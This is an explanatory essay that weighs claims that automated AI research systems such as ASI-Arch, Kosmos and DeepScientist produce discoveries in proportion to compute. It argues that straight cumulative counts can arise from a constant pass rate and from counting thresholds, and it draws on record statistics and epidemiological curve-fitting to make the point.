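# Judging claims that AI research discovery scales predictably with compute

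## What it means to say that discovery scales with compute

A discovery-scaling claim is a claim that the number or quality of research findings rises predictably with the computing power (compute) used to look for them. Xu, Liu and colleagues made one in July 2025, in the first version of *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, when they announced the "first empirical scaling law for scientific discovery itself". Their program, ASI-Arch, had used 20,000 hours of processor time to design and test neural networks, and the number of designs that beat an existing one had risen steadily with the hours used.

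The term "scaling law" comes from the study of language models, where it has a fairly exact meaning.

### Ordinary scaling laws

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text from the tokens before it. A token is a word or a fragment of a word. The model's parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the network, and its size is the number of parameters. Training runs the model over a large amount of text, measured in tokens, and gradually adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions.

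The loss measures how bad a model's predictions are. The surprise of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so a less probable token has a higher surprise. As Greene explains in *Compression and Intelligence* (2026), the loss is the average surprise per token. Training loss is this average on the text the model is learning from; researchers also compute it on text they kept out of training. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as if ten next tokens were equally likely. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, treats loss and perplexity as equivalent in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026).

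Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. They estimated the compute of each run at about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. When they split the compute well between a larger model and more text, the loss L followed a simple formula:

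L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here C is the training compute and C₀ is a constant that depends on details such as how the text is cut into tokens. This is a power law: multiplying the compute by a fixed factor always shrinks the loss by a fixed factor, and on a graph with two logarithmic axes the points lie on a straight line. The exponent is small. Ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes roughly a million times the compute. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys the published fits, and that survey puts nearly all the exponents close to 0.05 when the formula has this pure form. Many researchers now add a floor, a loss that no amount of compute removes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style treatment of deep learning, uses this version as its basic definition:

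L = L∞ + A / C^α

L∞ is the floor, A is a constant, and α says how fast the remaining loss shrinks.

So an ordinary scaling law already describes diminishing returns. It is valuable because it can be used to forecast. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes one such forecast. The company fitted a curve with a floor to the losses of small models, each trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without looking at any partial results, the team extended the curve to predict GPT-4's final loss on a body of OpenAI's own code that was not in the training data. The actual loss was very close to the forecast. Because the forecast could have turned out wrong, it was a much harder test than drawing a smooth line through existing points.

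Even a curve that fits well is reliable only over a limited range. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) points out that several curves can have similar errors on the nearest unseen runs and still disagree widely at much larger compute. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats a scaling law as a local empirical model, since the slope can change from one experimental regime to another.

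Loss is also an incomplete measure of ability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. Loss leaves out the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and gets rewards for doing them well. That stage can greatly affect capability. Lorica, in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), notes that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Researchers therefore also report benchmark accuracy, the share of questions in a fixed test set that a model answers correctly. Loss also changes with the training data and with the way a model cuts text into tokens, which makes comparisons between model families awkward, as the blog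 Don't Worry About the Vase points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). This matters less within a single search, where every design can use the same text and tokens.

### How an automated search works

Discovery-scaling claims are about automated searches for better designs, not about making one model larger. An automated search is a program, now usually built on language models, that proposes, tests and selects candidate designs in a loop. A candidate may be an architecture (the arrangement of computations inside a network), an optimizer (the rule for adjusting parameters during training) or some other program.

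One pass round the loop goes roughly like this:

1. Propose. A language model receives the records of some earlier candidates and their results, often with notes from the research literature, and suggests a change.
2. Implement. A language model writes the change as code. Automatic checks reject code that crashes, repeats an old idea or lets the network peek at the tokens it should be predicting.
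3. Train. The program trains a small network of the new design for a short time. This small size and short run are the exploration scale. In ASI-Arch it meant 20 million parameters, tiny by current standards.
4. Score. The program measures the loss and the benchmark accuracy, and may add a grade from another language model.
5. Select. High scorers enter a pool, and the next proposals start from designs in that pool.

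A candidate counts as a discovery when it beats the model baseline, an existing design that the researchers chose for comparison. The researchers also decide whether beating it means lower loss, higher accuracy, or some mixture, and whether any improvement counts or only a large one.

*Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) describes a small-scale search that ran for 80 iterations and produced 63 candidate evaluations. The researchers compared the candidate with the highest search score with three existing designs, first at 150 million parameters and then at about 1.3 billion. They report that it kept its lead at the larger size. Transfer means that a gain persists at a larger scale, on other data or in other code.

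ASI-Arch and that search both worked on linear attention. In a standard language model, the attention mechanism compares each token with every earlier one, so computation grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention instead keeps a running memory of fixed size, so computation grows only in proportion to the length. There are many ways to write to and read from such a memory, so a search has many designs to try.

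A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one graphics processor, the kind of chip used to train most neural networks. A hundred chips running for a little over eight days use 20,000 GPU-hours. A random seed is the number that starts a computer's random-number generator, which sets a network's initial parameters and the order of its training text. If the same design is trained twice with different seeds, the two scores will be slightly different. This variation, called seed noise, matters whenever a candidate's lead over the baseline is small.

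### Three curves with compute on the horizontal axis

Someone who says that discovery scales with compute may have any of three graphs in mind.

The count curve shows the cumulative number of finds, which are candidates that beat the model baseline, so it can never go down. The July 2025 claim is based on this curve. *Saturating Scaling Laws for Equational Discovery* (2026) describes that claim as a law linear in compute, in which doubling the computing hours doubles the number of finds.

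The best-so-far curve shows the score of the best candidate up to that point. It cannot go down either, but it typically rises in steps, with long flat stretches between new records. Of the three curves, it is the most like an ordinary scaling law, because its vertical axis shows how good a candidate is, while the count curve's shows how many passed a threshold.

The success curve concerns one fixed problem, such as a programming exercise or a target score, and shows the chance of having solved it after a given number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

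1 − (1 − p)^k

This rises quickly at first and then flattens out just under 100%, because a problem needs solving only once.

An invented example shows how one search can produce all three. Suppose the baseline model has a benchmark accuracy of 40.0% and each candidate takes 10 GPU-hours to test. One candidate in 20 beats the baseline, but only one in 400 reaches 41.5%, the researchers' fixed target. The best-so-far column gives the value for a typical run.

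| Candidates tested | GPU-hours | Expected finds so far | Best accuracy so far | Chance of having reached 41.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 5 | 41.0% | 22% |
| 200 | 2,000 | 10 | 41.3% | 39% |
| 400 | 4,000 | 20 | 41.7% | 63% |
| 800 | 8,000 | 40 | 42.0% | 87% |

When compute doubles from 4,000 to 8,000 GPU-hours, the number of finds also doubles. The best accuracy rises by about a third of a percentage point, the same gain as the previous doubling gave with half as much additional compute. The chance of hitting the target rises from 63% to 87%, and more compute can add at most 13 points. A press release could therefore truthfully say that "discoveries grow in proportion to compute", even though returns are falling fast on the other two measures. The count curve is straight even though the imaginary search did not improve as it ran. Candidate 800 had the same chances as candidate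 1, and a constant hit rate is enough to produce a straight line.

The horizontal axis can also mislead, because "compute" may refer to different budgets, and a well-tested scaling law for one is not evidence of a law for another. *From Search to Research* (2026), a study of automated research in finance, separates the compute used to train a language model, the compute a trained model uses on a single problem, and the compute used in a research process where an agent runs experiments and revises its ideas based on the results. More of the last kind helps only to the extent that the agent uses the feedback to make better revisions.

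OpenAI's work on GPT-4 shows how two of them can appear in the same data. Besides the loss, the team forecast the model's pass rate on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems. The pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed, which is p in the formula above. Using models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, the team found that the average logarithm of the pass rate followed an approximate power law in training compute, and it registered its predictions before training ended. The predictions were accurate for most groups of problems, although GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest group. Training compute raised p predictably, and extra attempts would have raised k, but neither effect shows how many new problems worth solving or new designs worth having a larger budget would produce.

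### What rests on the answer

The idea that research might have its own scaling laws is slightly older than ASI-Arch. In April 2025, Liu, Wang and colleagues suggested in *A Vision for Auto Research with LLM Agents* that power laws like those for model loss might appear once AI agents carried out whole research workflows. If so, a forecaster could estimate next year's research output from next year's supply of chips.

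How many more discoveries extra compute would produce depends on whether each discovery takes the same amount of compute. In *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical paper on discovery by AI, the extra compute needed for the next discovery grows as D^(α − 1), where D is the number of discoveries so far and α measures how quickly discoveries become harder. This α is unrelated to the exponent for loss. If α is 1, every discovery takes the same compute, and the count rises in a straight line with total compute. If α is 2, the hundredth discovery takes ten times as much compute as the tenth. Quadrupling the total compute spent on the search would then only double the number of discoveries, rather than quadruple it as when α is 1. Forecasts based on these two values would differ greatly after several years of rapid growth in computing power.

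The stakes are higher when the findings improve AI itself. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a feedback loop in which more capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour raises total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. The second step is the doubtful one, because research also needs experiments, and experiments need chips. Davidson thinks AI labour has already roughly doubled the speed of progress without reaching that limit, but still considers a later compute bottleneck plausible.

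A discovery-scaling claim bears on this link, but it can count against faster progress as well as for it. If the number of finds is proportional to compute, a fixed stock of chips yields finds at a steady rate, and progress does not accelerate. For progress to speed up without more chips, better AI would have to raise the number of finds per GPU-hour or make each find worth more.

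## The case that discoveries grow in proportion to compute

Chips become faster and more numerous every year, but the people who design neural networks can still read only so many papers and try only so many ideas. Xu and colleagues argued in 2025 that this limit was becoming a severe bottleneck, and that a program able to run the whole research cycle would remove it. A laboratory could then get more discoveries by buying more computing time. ASI-Arch, their search for linear attention designs, is the best-known attempt to show this.

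### How ASI-Arch searched

ASI-Arch uses three modules built on language models. The Researcher proposes designs, the Engineer trains and scores them, and the Analyzer looks for the reasons behind each result. The search began from DeltaNet, a human-designed linear attention network that also served as the baseline model. When DeltaNet reads a token, it looks up what its memory already holds for that token and adds only the correction.

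Before each proposal, the Researcher received five records of earlier experiments from a pool of the 50 best designs so far. Each record held the reasoning behind a design, its code, its results, an analysis of them and related ideas from the literature. The pool stayed fixed for the first 200 experiments because Xu and colleagues wanted the early designs to be varied. After that, the program refreshed it after every 50 new designs. Many copies of the search ran in parallel and shared one database.

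The Engineer trains each design at exploration scale, with 20 million parameters and a billion tokens of text. If a run looks faulty, the Engineer stops it early and sends the code back for repair. To save time, a finished network answers only 500 questions from each benchmark. The program then computes a fitness score with three parts:

- σ(improvement in loss over DeltaNet)
- σ(improvement in benchmark accuracy over DeltaNet)
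- a grade from a language model acting as judge

Here σ is the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that is steep around zero and flattens out for large positive and negative values. Linear attention designs usually differ only slightly in performance, and the steep middle helps to separate them. The flat ends stop a design from winning on one extreme result. The judge grades each design from 1 to 10, considering its novelty, complexity and efficiency as well as its results. Xu and colleagues set DeltaNet's grade at 5 and gave a 10 to Gated DeltaNet, a later human design with a gate that lets old memories fade. The program rejects any design whose loss is more than 10% below DeltaNet's, on the assumption that the network can see the tokens it is supposed to predict.

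After the scoring, the Analyzer compares the design with its parent and with other designs derived from the same parent, to judge which change made the difference. It then describes the design's main weakness and uses that description to search a store of about 150 ideas from the literature. Xu and colleagues filled the store by having a language model extract one to three ideas from each of nearly 100 papers on linear attention. Each entry gives the problem the idea was meant to solve, the method, and the state of research at the time. If a design recalls distant text poorly, for example, the search leads the next Researcher to methods that people have tried for that problem.

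Xu and colleagues first tested designs at 20 million parameters, in 1,773 experiments that used about 10,000 GPU-hours, or between five and six GPU-hours each. They then retrained about 400 of the promising designs at 340 million parameters, again on a billion tokens, using roughly another 10,000 GPU-hours. Finally, they trained five leading designs at the same size on 15 billion tokens.

### A steady count and its explanation

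In the first version, 106 designs passed the filters as better than existing ones. That is about one for every 17 experiments, or one for every 190 GPU-hours if the first two stages are both counted. When Xu and colleagues plotted the running total of these designs against compute, the points lay close to a straight line.

PathGateFusionNet is one of the discoveries counted. It sends information through several parallel paths and sets the weight of each path in two steps. The first step divides the weight between a direct copy of the input and everything that depends on context. The second divides the contextual share among a short-range path, a long-range path and DeltaNet's own memory. Most of the successful designs likewise rearranged familiar parts, such as gates and convolutions, and seldom used exotic ones.

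In many kinds of search, the easy finds come first and later ones take longer, which would bend a line of discoveries plotted against compute downwards. ASI-Arch's line did not bend much over 1,773 experiments, so at least the designs able to pass its filters had not started to run out. Someone planning a search twice as long would have had good reason to expect about twice as many of these designs.

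Xu and colleagues go further and claim that the language models got better at designing networks as results accumulated. Their evidence is the pool of the 50 best designs. Its average fitness rose quickly and then levelled off, which they attribute to the sigmoid, since large late gains add little to the score. The pool's raw average benchmark accuracy kept rising, and its raw average loss kept falling.

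This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the best 50 of a large group are better than the best 50 of a small one. If scores follow a bell curve and the designs never improve, the average of the top 50 rises from about 1.3 standard deviations above the mean after 200 experiments to about 2.3 after 1,773. The average score of each new batch of 50 would be a better test of whether the designs are improving, because every batch is the same size.

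A second piece of evidence is where the designs' ideas came from. Xu and colleagues had a language model trace each component of each design to one of three origins: the stored literature, the analysis of earlier experiments, or the Researcher's own invention. Earlier experiments were the source of 44.8% of components in the finds and 37.7% in the other designs. Original ideas made up 6.6% of components in the finds and 10.4% in the rest. If experience separates good designs from mediocre ones, then compute spent on early experiments also improves later designs, and the hit rate could stay steady even as the easy finds run out. But the gap is only seven percentage points, and it depends on a language model's guesses about origins. Later designs also had more experience to draw on, so the difference could partly reflect when the finds occurred.

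### What the revision changed

The first version, *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, compared the new designs to Move 37, a 2016 move by the Go program AlphaGo that human experts had not foreseen, and described the system as artificial superintelligence for AI research. In October 2026 Xu and colleagues issued a revision under the plainer title *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*. The revised abstract reports 105 architectures instead of 106 and no longer mentions a scaling law. Its headline claim is now that the best design's improvement over DeltaNet is nearly three times that of Mamba2, a well-known human design.

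The body of the revision still states that more compute "translates reliably into more discoveries", and it includes a plot of finds against the number of experiments. For the first stage, a plot against GPU-hours should have much the same shape, since experiments at 20 million parameters used about the same compute on average. The revision drops the suggestion that the line is a general law of scientific discovery. "Reliably" is also a looser word than "linearly", because a curve with falling returns could satisfy it as long as it kept rising. The revision is therefore easier to defend than the original but less useful for forecasting. Readers who know only the first version may still take the stronger claim as current, as *Saturating Scaling Laws for Equational Discovery* did in May 2026, before the revision came out.

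### Similar claims from other systems

One search for one kind of network would be thin support for a general law, but *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) reported a straight line in very different work. Kosmos is a system from the company Edison Scientific that analyses scientific data. A scientist supplies a dataset and a broad question, such as which metabolic changes protect a cooled brain from injury, and the system works on it for up to 12 hours. In each cycle it runs up to ten tasks in parallel, some to write and run analysis code and others to search the literature. It adds summaries of the results to a shared record, which it uses to choose its next tasks. In an average run, it reads 1,500 papers, executes 42,000 lines of code and produces three or four reports.

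The horizontal axis here is the number of cycles, and the vertical axis is the number of valuable findings, as estimated by seven academic groups working with the company. By their estimates, the number of valuable findings rose linearly over a run, up to the 20 cycles that Mitchener and colleagues tested. This count has an advantage over ASI-Arch's, because specialists' judgment is a better measure of what is worth knowing than a benchmark threshold. But there were few groups, and they were collaborators rather than outsiders.

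Some of the findings may also have been wrong. Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three reports and asked expert scientists to check each one without seeing the code or the paper behind it. The experts confirmed 79.4% overall. They could reproduce 85.5% of the statements based on data analysis and found support for 82.1% of those based on the literature, but judged only 57.9% accurate among those that combined the two into an interpretation. An interpretation is usually what makes a result a discovery rather than just a calculation, so this figure matters most for a count of findings. It is also the least certain, because it represents 11 correct interpretations out of only 19, and the true rate could easily be 20 points higher or lower.

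The same groups estimated how long the work would have taken them. For a full run of 20 cycles the average answer was 6.14 months, with a standard deviation of 2.49 months. Between cycle 5 and cycle 20 the estimate roughly doubled, although the number of cycles had quadrupled. If the relation is a power law, its exponent is

log 2 / log 4 = 0.5

so the value of a run, measured in expert time, grows with the square root of the cycles. Proportional growth would have an exponent of 1 and would have quadrupled the estimate.

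The result is still compatible with a straight line that starts above zero. Suppose the expert time is proportional to 10 + n, where n is the number of cycles. It then doubles between cycle 5 and cycle 20, from 15 units to 30. At cycle 10, this line gives 20 units and the square-root curve gives about 21, and seven rough estimates are far too few to detect that difference. The two would differ clearly only in longer runs. At 80 cycles, the line gives three times the value of a 20-cycle run, while the square-root curve gives twice that value. On either reading, four times the compute produced about twice the research. Over this range, the expert-time estimates therefore support a linear relationship but not a proportional one.

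Mitchener and colleagues also estimated the work in each run without relying on the groups' impressions. They allowed a human expert 15 minutes for every paper that Kosmos read and two hours for every data analysis, which came to about 4.1 months of work per run. This estimate will rise in proportion to compute almost by definition, because a longer run reads more papers and performs more analyses. It measures labour, some of which may not lead to a discovery.

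*DeepScientist* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a direct test because it deliberately varied the amount of compute. Its system takes a published method, looks for its limitations and tries to invent something better. A language model first grades each new idea for usefulness, quality and how much the system could learn by trying it. The system then implements the most promising idea on top of the published code, and runs further experiments and writes a paper only if the result beats the original. Over about 20,000 GPU-hours and three problems, it produced some 5,000 ideas and tested about 1,100, of which 21 succeeded.

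The three problems were finding which AI agent in a group caused a failure, speeding up a language model's output, and detecting text written by AI. The gains varied greatly in size, which a count of successes doesn't show. On one version of the first problem, accuracy rose from 16.67% to 47.46%. On the second, speed rose from 190.25 to 193.90 tokens per second, or 1.9%.

To test scaling, Weng and colleagues ran the system for one week on different numbers of GPUs. Each GPU worked on a different limitation of an existing method, and all regularly shared results through a common memory. Runs with one or two GPUs found no improvements, while four GPUs found one, eight found four and sixteen found eleven. Weng and colleagues call this near-linear, but the growth from four GPUs to sixteen was much steeper than proportional, since four times the hardware gave eleven times as many improvements.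 They suggest that the shared memory is responsible, because each GPU benefits from the others' successes and failures.

There were only 16 finds from 31 GPU-weeks of work, so chance could have affected the results. The last column of this table shows how those 16 finds would be spread if every GPU had the same chance of success and sharing made no difference.

| GPUs, for one week | Improvements found | Expected at a constant rate per GPU |
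|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1 | 2.1 |
| 8 | 4 | 4.1 |
| 16 | 11 | 8.3 |

If the rate of finds per GPU were constant, the largest run would get 11 or more of the 16 finds about one time in eight, so this result is only weak evidence that the shared memory raised the rate. It is stronger evidence against steeply falling returns, because if finds had grown only with the square root of the number of GPUs, a result this lopsided would occur less than 1% of the time. Both calculations assume that finds are independent, which is doubtful in a system that builds each success on the last. With that reservation, this is the best evidence in the group that a search can use more hardware at once without much loss of efficiency.

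The one-week test does not show that a longer search would keep producing discoveries at the same rate. The largest run used 16 GPUs for a week, or about 2,700 GPU-hours, and produced one discovery for every 240 GPU-hours or so. The project as a whole used about 950 GPU-hours for each of its 21 successes. At the test's rate, its 20,000 GPU-hours would have produced around 80. The two figures may cover somewhat different work, but the gap is large enough to make extrapolating from one week to a longer project risky. Adding GPUs in the test also meant working on more limitations, and a published method has only so many worth fixing.

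Weng and colleagues do not credit raw compute for their system's discoveries. They tested 100 randomly chosen ideas for each of three problems, and practically none succeeded. The ideas that the system selected succeeded roughly 2% of the time, a rate that would have given about six successes in 300 tests. They estimate that testing all 5,000 ideas would have taken more than 100,000 GPU-hours. Their experts also examined 300 failed trials and found that about 60% had ended early because of programming errors. The number of discoveries this system makes with a given amount of compute therefore depends on how well it chooses ideas and writes code. Better language models could raise that number on the same chips.

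Evidence from the AI Scientist concerns the quality of papers rather than their number. The system generates an idea, runs experiments, then writes and reviews a machine-learning paper. In *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) varied how many experiments the system could try for one paper, limiting each experiment to an hour. They scored 30 papers at each of four budgets and report a "strong correlation" between compute per paper and quality. *New AI scientist conducts its own research* (2026), a news item from the University of British Columbia, where several of the researchers work, says that simply giving the system more compute can improve the papers.

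The scores came from an automated reviewer, which is a language model. Lu and colleagues tested it on real conference papers from 2025 and found that it predicted acceptance with a balanced accuracy of 66%, where guessing would give about 50%. Human reviewers also reached 66% in an earlier study on a comparable set of papers. The automated reviewer is therefore reasonable for comparing averages over 30 papers, but poor for judging any single paper. The improvement was modest, with average scores at all four budgets between 3.2 and 4.0. This result supports the claim that a system of this kind can turn extra compute into somewhat better work. It does not imply that doubling the compute doubles a paper's quality, and Lu and colleagues do not fit a law to the four points.

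The system's papers also got better when it used newer language models, and the model's release date accounted for about half of the variation in scores. This trend may matter more over several years. A company that is adding chips would normally be getting better models at the same time, so its output could rise faster than a test with one fixed model would predict.

### If human attention is the bottleneck

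Behind the individual results is an argument that would still have some force if every one of these plots were flawed. Suppose a discovery takes h hours of human attention and c GPU-hours, and a laboratory has H hours and C GPU-hours to spend each month. The number of discoveries it can make is

min(H / h, C / c)

Suppose a laboratory has 2,000 hours of researchers' time and 20,000 GPU-hours a month, and each discovery takes 200 hours of each. The researchers have time for 10 discoveries and the chips have capacity for 100, so the laboratory makes 10, and more chips would not raise that number. Now suppose automation cuts the human time per discovery from 200 hours to 5. The researchers could then handle 400 discoveries, so the chips become the limit and output rises to 100. Output then doubles each time the number of chips doubles, until it reaches 400 and human time is the limit again.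 On this account, the proportional growth in ASI-Arch is to be expected once a machine has taken over the human part of the work.

The history of AI gives the argument some support. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) summarises the computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that, since the 1950s, breakthroughs have come more often from simple methods that could use growing amounts of compute than from methods built on human expertise. More compute also lets researchers test more of their ideas, and this should be even more true when programs, rather than people, write and supervise the experiments. However, Sutton's observation is about methods for making AI systems perform well, and applying it to methods for doing research requires a further assumption.

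The argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that c stays constant, which is the α = 1 case in *NOVA*. Whether it does depends on how easy the remaining discoveries are to find. If a few are much easier to find than the rest, a search finds those early, and each later discovery takes more compute than the last. If a great many are about equally easy to find, the compute needed per discovery stays level. Small variations on a linear attention network could well be of this second kind, which would explain ASI-Arch's straight line but wouldn't imply the same for harder problems.

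The second requirement is that h becomes small. So far, people have remained involved in most of these systems. Three experts supervised DeepScientist, checking its results and removing false ones. To test the AI Scientist in real peer review, Lu and colleagues picked the most promising work by hand at every stage and submitted three papers, one of which scored high enough for acceptance at a workshop. With Kosmos, about one statement in five did not hold up when an expert checked it, so anyone relying on a report has to do some checking too. Weng and colleagues conclude that validating and filtering ideas is the new bottleneck. If each discovery still needs five hours of an expert's time, as in the example, output can grow in proportion to compute only until the available expert time runs out.

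## The objection that the straight line comes from how discoveries are counted

Sceptics accept that ASI-Arch's total rose in a nearly straight line. Their objection is that almost any search with a fixed standard of success would produce the same line. Suppose each trial beats the model baseline with probability p, regardless of what happened in earlier trials. After N trials, the expected number of finds is

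pN

and the actual count will typically differ from this by about √(Np(1 − p)). ASI-Arch's 105 finds in 1,773 experiments correspond to a p of 5.9%. A search that kept this pass rate and learned nothing would finish with 105 finds, give or take ten. At the halfway point, its total would typically be about five finds away from a line joining the start to the finish, which is hard to see on a graph 105 finds high.

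The slope of the line depends on the threshold for counting a design as a discovery, and the line doesn't show how valuable the discoveries are. In the results table that Xu and colleagues published for their larger models, the average benchmark accuracy of OutputAwareMultiScaleRouter is 2.48 points above Gated DeltaNet's, while that of AdaptiveEntropyGateNet is 0.27 points above. Each counts as one discovery. If a design had to be at least two points ahead to count, only about one in fifteen would qualify. The running total of those designs could still follow a straight line, but its slope would be much shallower.

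A count of discoveries can shrink sharply as the definition gets stricter. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a partly automated screening of 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The screening flagged 212 candidate solutions. Of the 200 that were graded, 63 were correct and 13 were meaningful, and most of those 13 were rediscoveries. If the problems were screened in random order, each of these totals would have risen in a roughly straight line. The shape of the graph would therefore not help a reader decide whether to count 212 discoveries, 63, 13 or only the few that were new.

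The same arithmetic could explain the straight line of findings from Kosmos, since a full run contains about 200 tasks and a constant chance of success per task would be enough to produce the line. Three of the seven discoveries that Mitchener and colleagues describe in detail reproduce findings from manuscripts that Kosmos did not consult during the run. These reproductions are good evidence that the system can do research, but they add less to knowledge than new results would.

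### Why cumulative plots look smooth

Each point on a cumulative plot includes every find in the points before it. The totals after 1,000 trials and after 1,010 trials have 1,000 trials in common, so they have to be close together. Suppose a search runs in ten equal batches, which yield 14, 8, 12, 6, 13, 9, 5, 14, 11 and 13 finds. The best batches have nearly three times as many finds as the worst. Yet a straight line fits the running total with an R-squared of 0.994. (R-squared is the share of the variation in the points that the line accounts for, so 1 is a perfect fit.)

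A steady decline in the pass rate is also hard to see. The table below shows what happens when the rate falls evenly during a search that ends with 105 finds. The calculation leaves out random noise, and the last column assumes the decline continues at the same pace.

| Pass rate at the end, compared with the start | R-squared of a straight line | Finds if the search runs for as long again |
|---|---|---|
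| The same | 1.000 | 105 |
| One half | 0.993 | 35 |
| One quarter | 0.977 | 7 |
| Zero | 0.938 | 0 |

The fitted line predicts another 105 finds in every row. That forecast is three times too high in the row with an R-squared of 0.993, a value that would look impressive in a paper. Even a search that has stopped finding anything gets an R-squared above 0.9.

Epidemiologists have run into the same problem when fitting curves to running totals of cases in an outbreak. In *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*, King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2015) simulated epidemics with a known transmission rate. They created 500 datasets at each of three levels of measurement noise, then fitted a standard model to both the weekly cases and the running totals. The estimates were about right on average either way. But with running totals, the model seemed to fit the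 data very well, and the margins of error were far too narrow. Intervals that should have contained the true value 99% of the time contained it only about 25% of the time. King and colleagues conclude that modellers should never fit models to running totals.

Published Ebola models show the same pattern. *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic* compares estimates of how many people each patient infects. The typical margin of error was about 85% narrower in models that used cumulative counts than in those that used counts for separate periods, such as weekly cases. This comparison covers only 16 estimates, and the models differed in other ways, so the simulations are stronger evidence.

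For a search, the equivalent of weekly cases is the number of finds in each batch. One of ASI-Arch's batches of 50 designs would contain about three finds on average. Chance alone would often change this to one or five, so a useful plot needs larger batches. Even when comparing the first half of the search with the second, a decline is hard to detect. If the pass rate had fallen by half from start to finish, the two halves would have had about 61 and 44 finds. Differences of ten are normal by chance, and a standard statistical test would miss the decline more often than not. With only 105 finds in total, the comparison would reveal a collapse in the pass rate but could not rule out a substantial decline.

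### From 1,773 experiments to 105 discoveries

ASI-Arch's pass rate of 5.9% combines two filters, the second of which depended heavily on the researchers' choices. To pass the first, a candidate had to beat DeltaNet, the search's starting point, on both loss and benchmark accuracy at exploration scale. Of the 1,773 candidates, 1,350 (76%) did. If passing this filter had been enough to count as a discovery, the search would have made one every seven or eight GPU-hours.

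Xu and colleagues give different numbers in their two versions for the next step, retraining at 340 million parameters. In the first version, 106 of about 400 designs passed, or 27%. In the revision, they chose about 150 designs and 105 passed, or 70%. The number of discoveries is almost the same, but the final test looks much harder to pass in the first version than in the revision.

On either account, most of the 1,350 candidates never reached the final test. If all of them had, a 70% pass rate would have produced 945 discoveries, and a 27% pass rate about 360. These figures are probably too high, because Xu and colleagues selected promising designs first and the rest would have passed less often. Even so, a team with a larger verification budget would have reported more discoveries from the same search, and a team that could test only 50 designs would have reported at most 50.

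This matters for the revision's graph, whose horizontal axis shows experiments rather than GPU-hours. It therefore leaves out the retraining, which took about half of the total compute. According to the first version's figures, another 10,000 GPU-hours would be enough to retrain 400 more of the waiting candidates, which could add as many as 106 discoveries without any new experiments. So the graph can't show how many discoveries a given amount of additional compute would produce.

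Results from a later system suggest that pass rates also vary widely between problems. *ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026) presents the same 105 architectures alongside a search for better reinforcement learning algorithms. The baseline for that search was GRPO, a widely used algorithm that trains a language model by comparing several of its answers to the same question. In 300 rounds, 10 candidates beat GRPO at exploration scale, a pass rate of 3.3% compared with 76% for the architectures. With a larger model, three of the 10 gave statistically significant improvements across all the domains tested. Even if finds accumulate in a straight line in both searches, the slope for algorithms could not have been predicted from the slope for architectures.

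### Requiring each find to beat the last

The count behaves very differently if the bar moves, so that a find must beat every earlier candidate and not just the original baseline. Statisticians call such a result a record. Franke, Wergen and Krug (2010), in *Records and sequences of records from random variables with a linear trend*, explain how often records occur when trials are independent and the search never improves. Each of the first n trials is equally likely to have the highest score, so the chance that the latest one is a record is 1/n. The expected number of records in N trials, counting the first trial as a record, is therefore

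1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N ≈ ln N + 0.577

For 1,773 trials this comes to about 8 records. The number is the same for any continuous distribution of scores, so it does not depend on how much linear attention designs differ. The variance, which *Record statistics of a strongly correlated time series* (2017) discusses, is also known. Here it gives a standard deviation of about 2.5, so nearly all such searches would set between 3 and 13 records. Doubling the number of trials would add only 0.7 of a record on average. A search that never improved would need more than 10⁴⁵ trials to reach 105 records.

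*ScientistTwo* (2026) gives a small example of a baseline that rises after a discovery. This automated research system first found a method with a relative gain of 10.9% over a human baseline. It then started from that method and found another that was 9.6% better than the first. The second gain is more informative than another method that only beat the human baseline, because it shows that the first method left room for improvement. Two steps are too few to show how the gains would change with more compute.

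If a search really does get better, records can accumulate in a straight line. Franke and colleagues analyse a series in which the average score rises by a fixed amount c with every trial. The chance of a record then stops falling towards zero and settles at a constant level, provided that extreme scores are not too common. For the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail, the chance at trial n is exactly

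(1 − e^(−c)) / (1 − e^(−nc))

where c is in units of the distribution's scale. As n grows, this approaches 1 − e^(−c). A long, straight line of records would therefore be much stronger evidence for a discovery-scaling claim than a straight line of designs that beat DeltaNet, because independent trials with a constant chance of success could not produce it.

The record count is a weak test of whether a search is improving, however. If the scores follow a Gumbel distribution, a substantial improvement of one standard deviation in the average design over 1,773 trials would raise the expected number of records only from 8.1 to 8.8. An improvement of five standard deviations would raise it to between 12 and 13, but a search that was not improving would sometimes set that many by luck.

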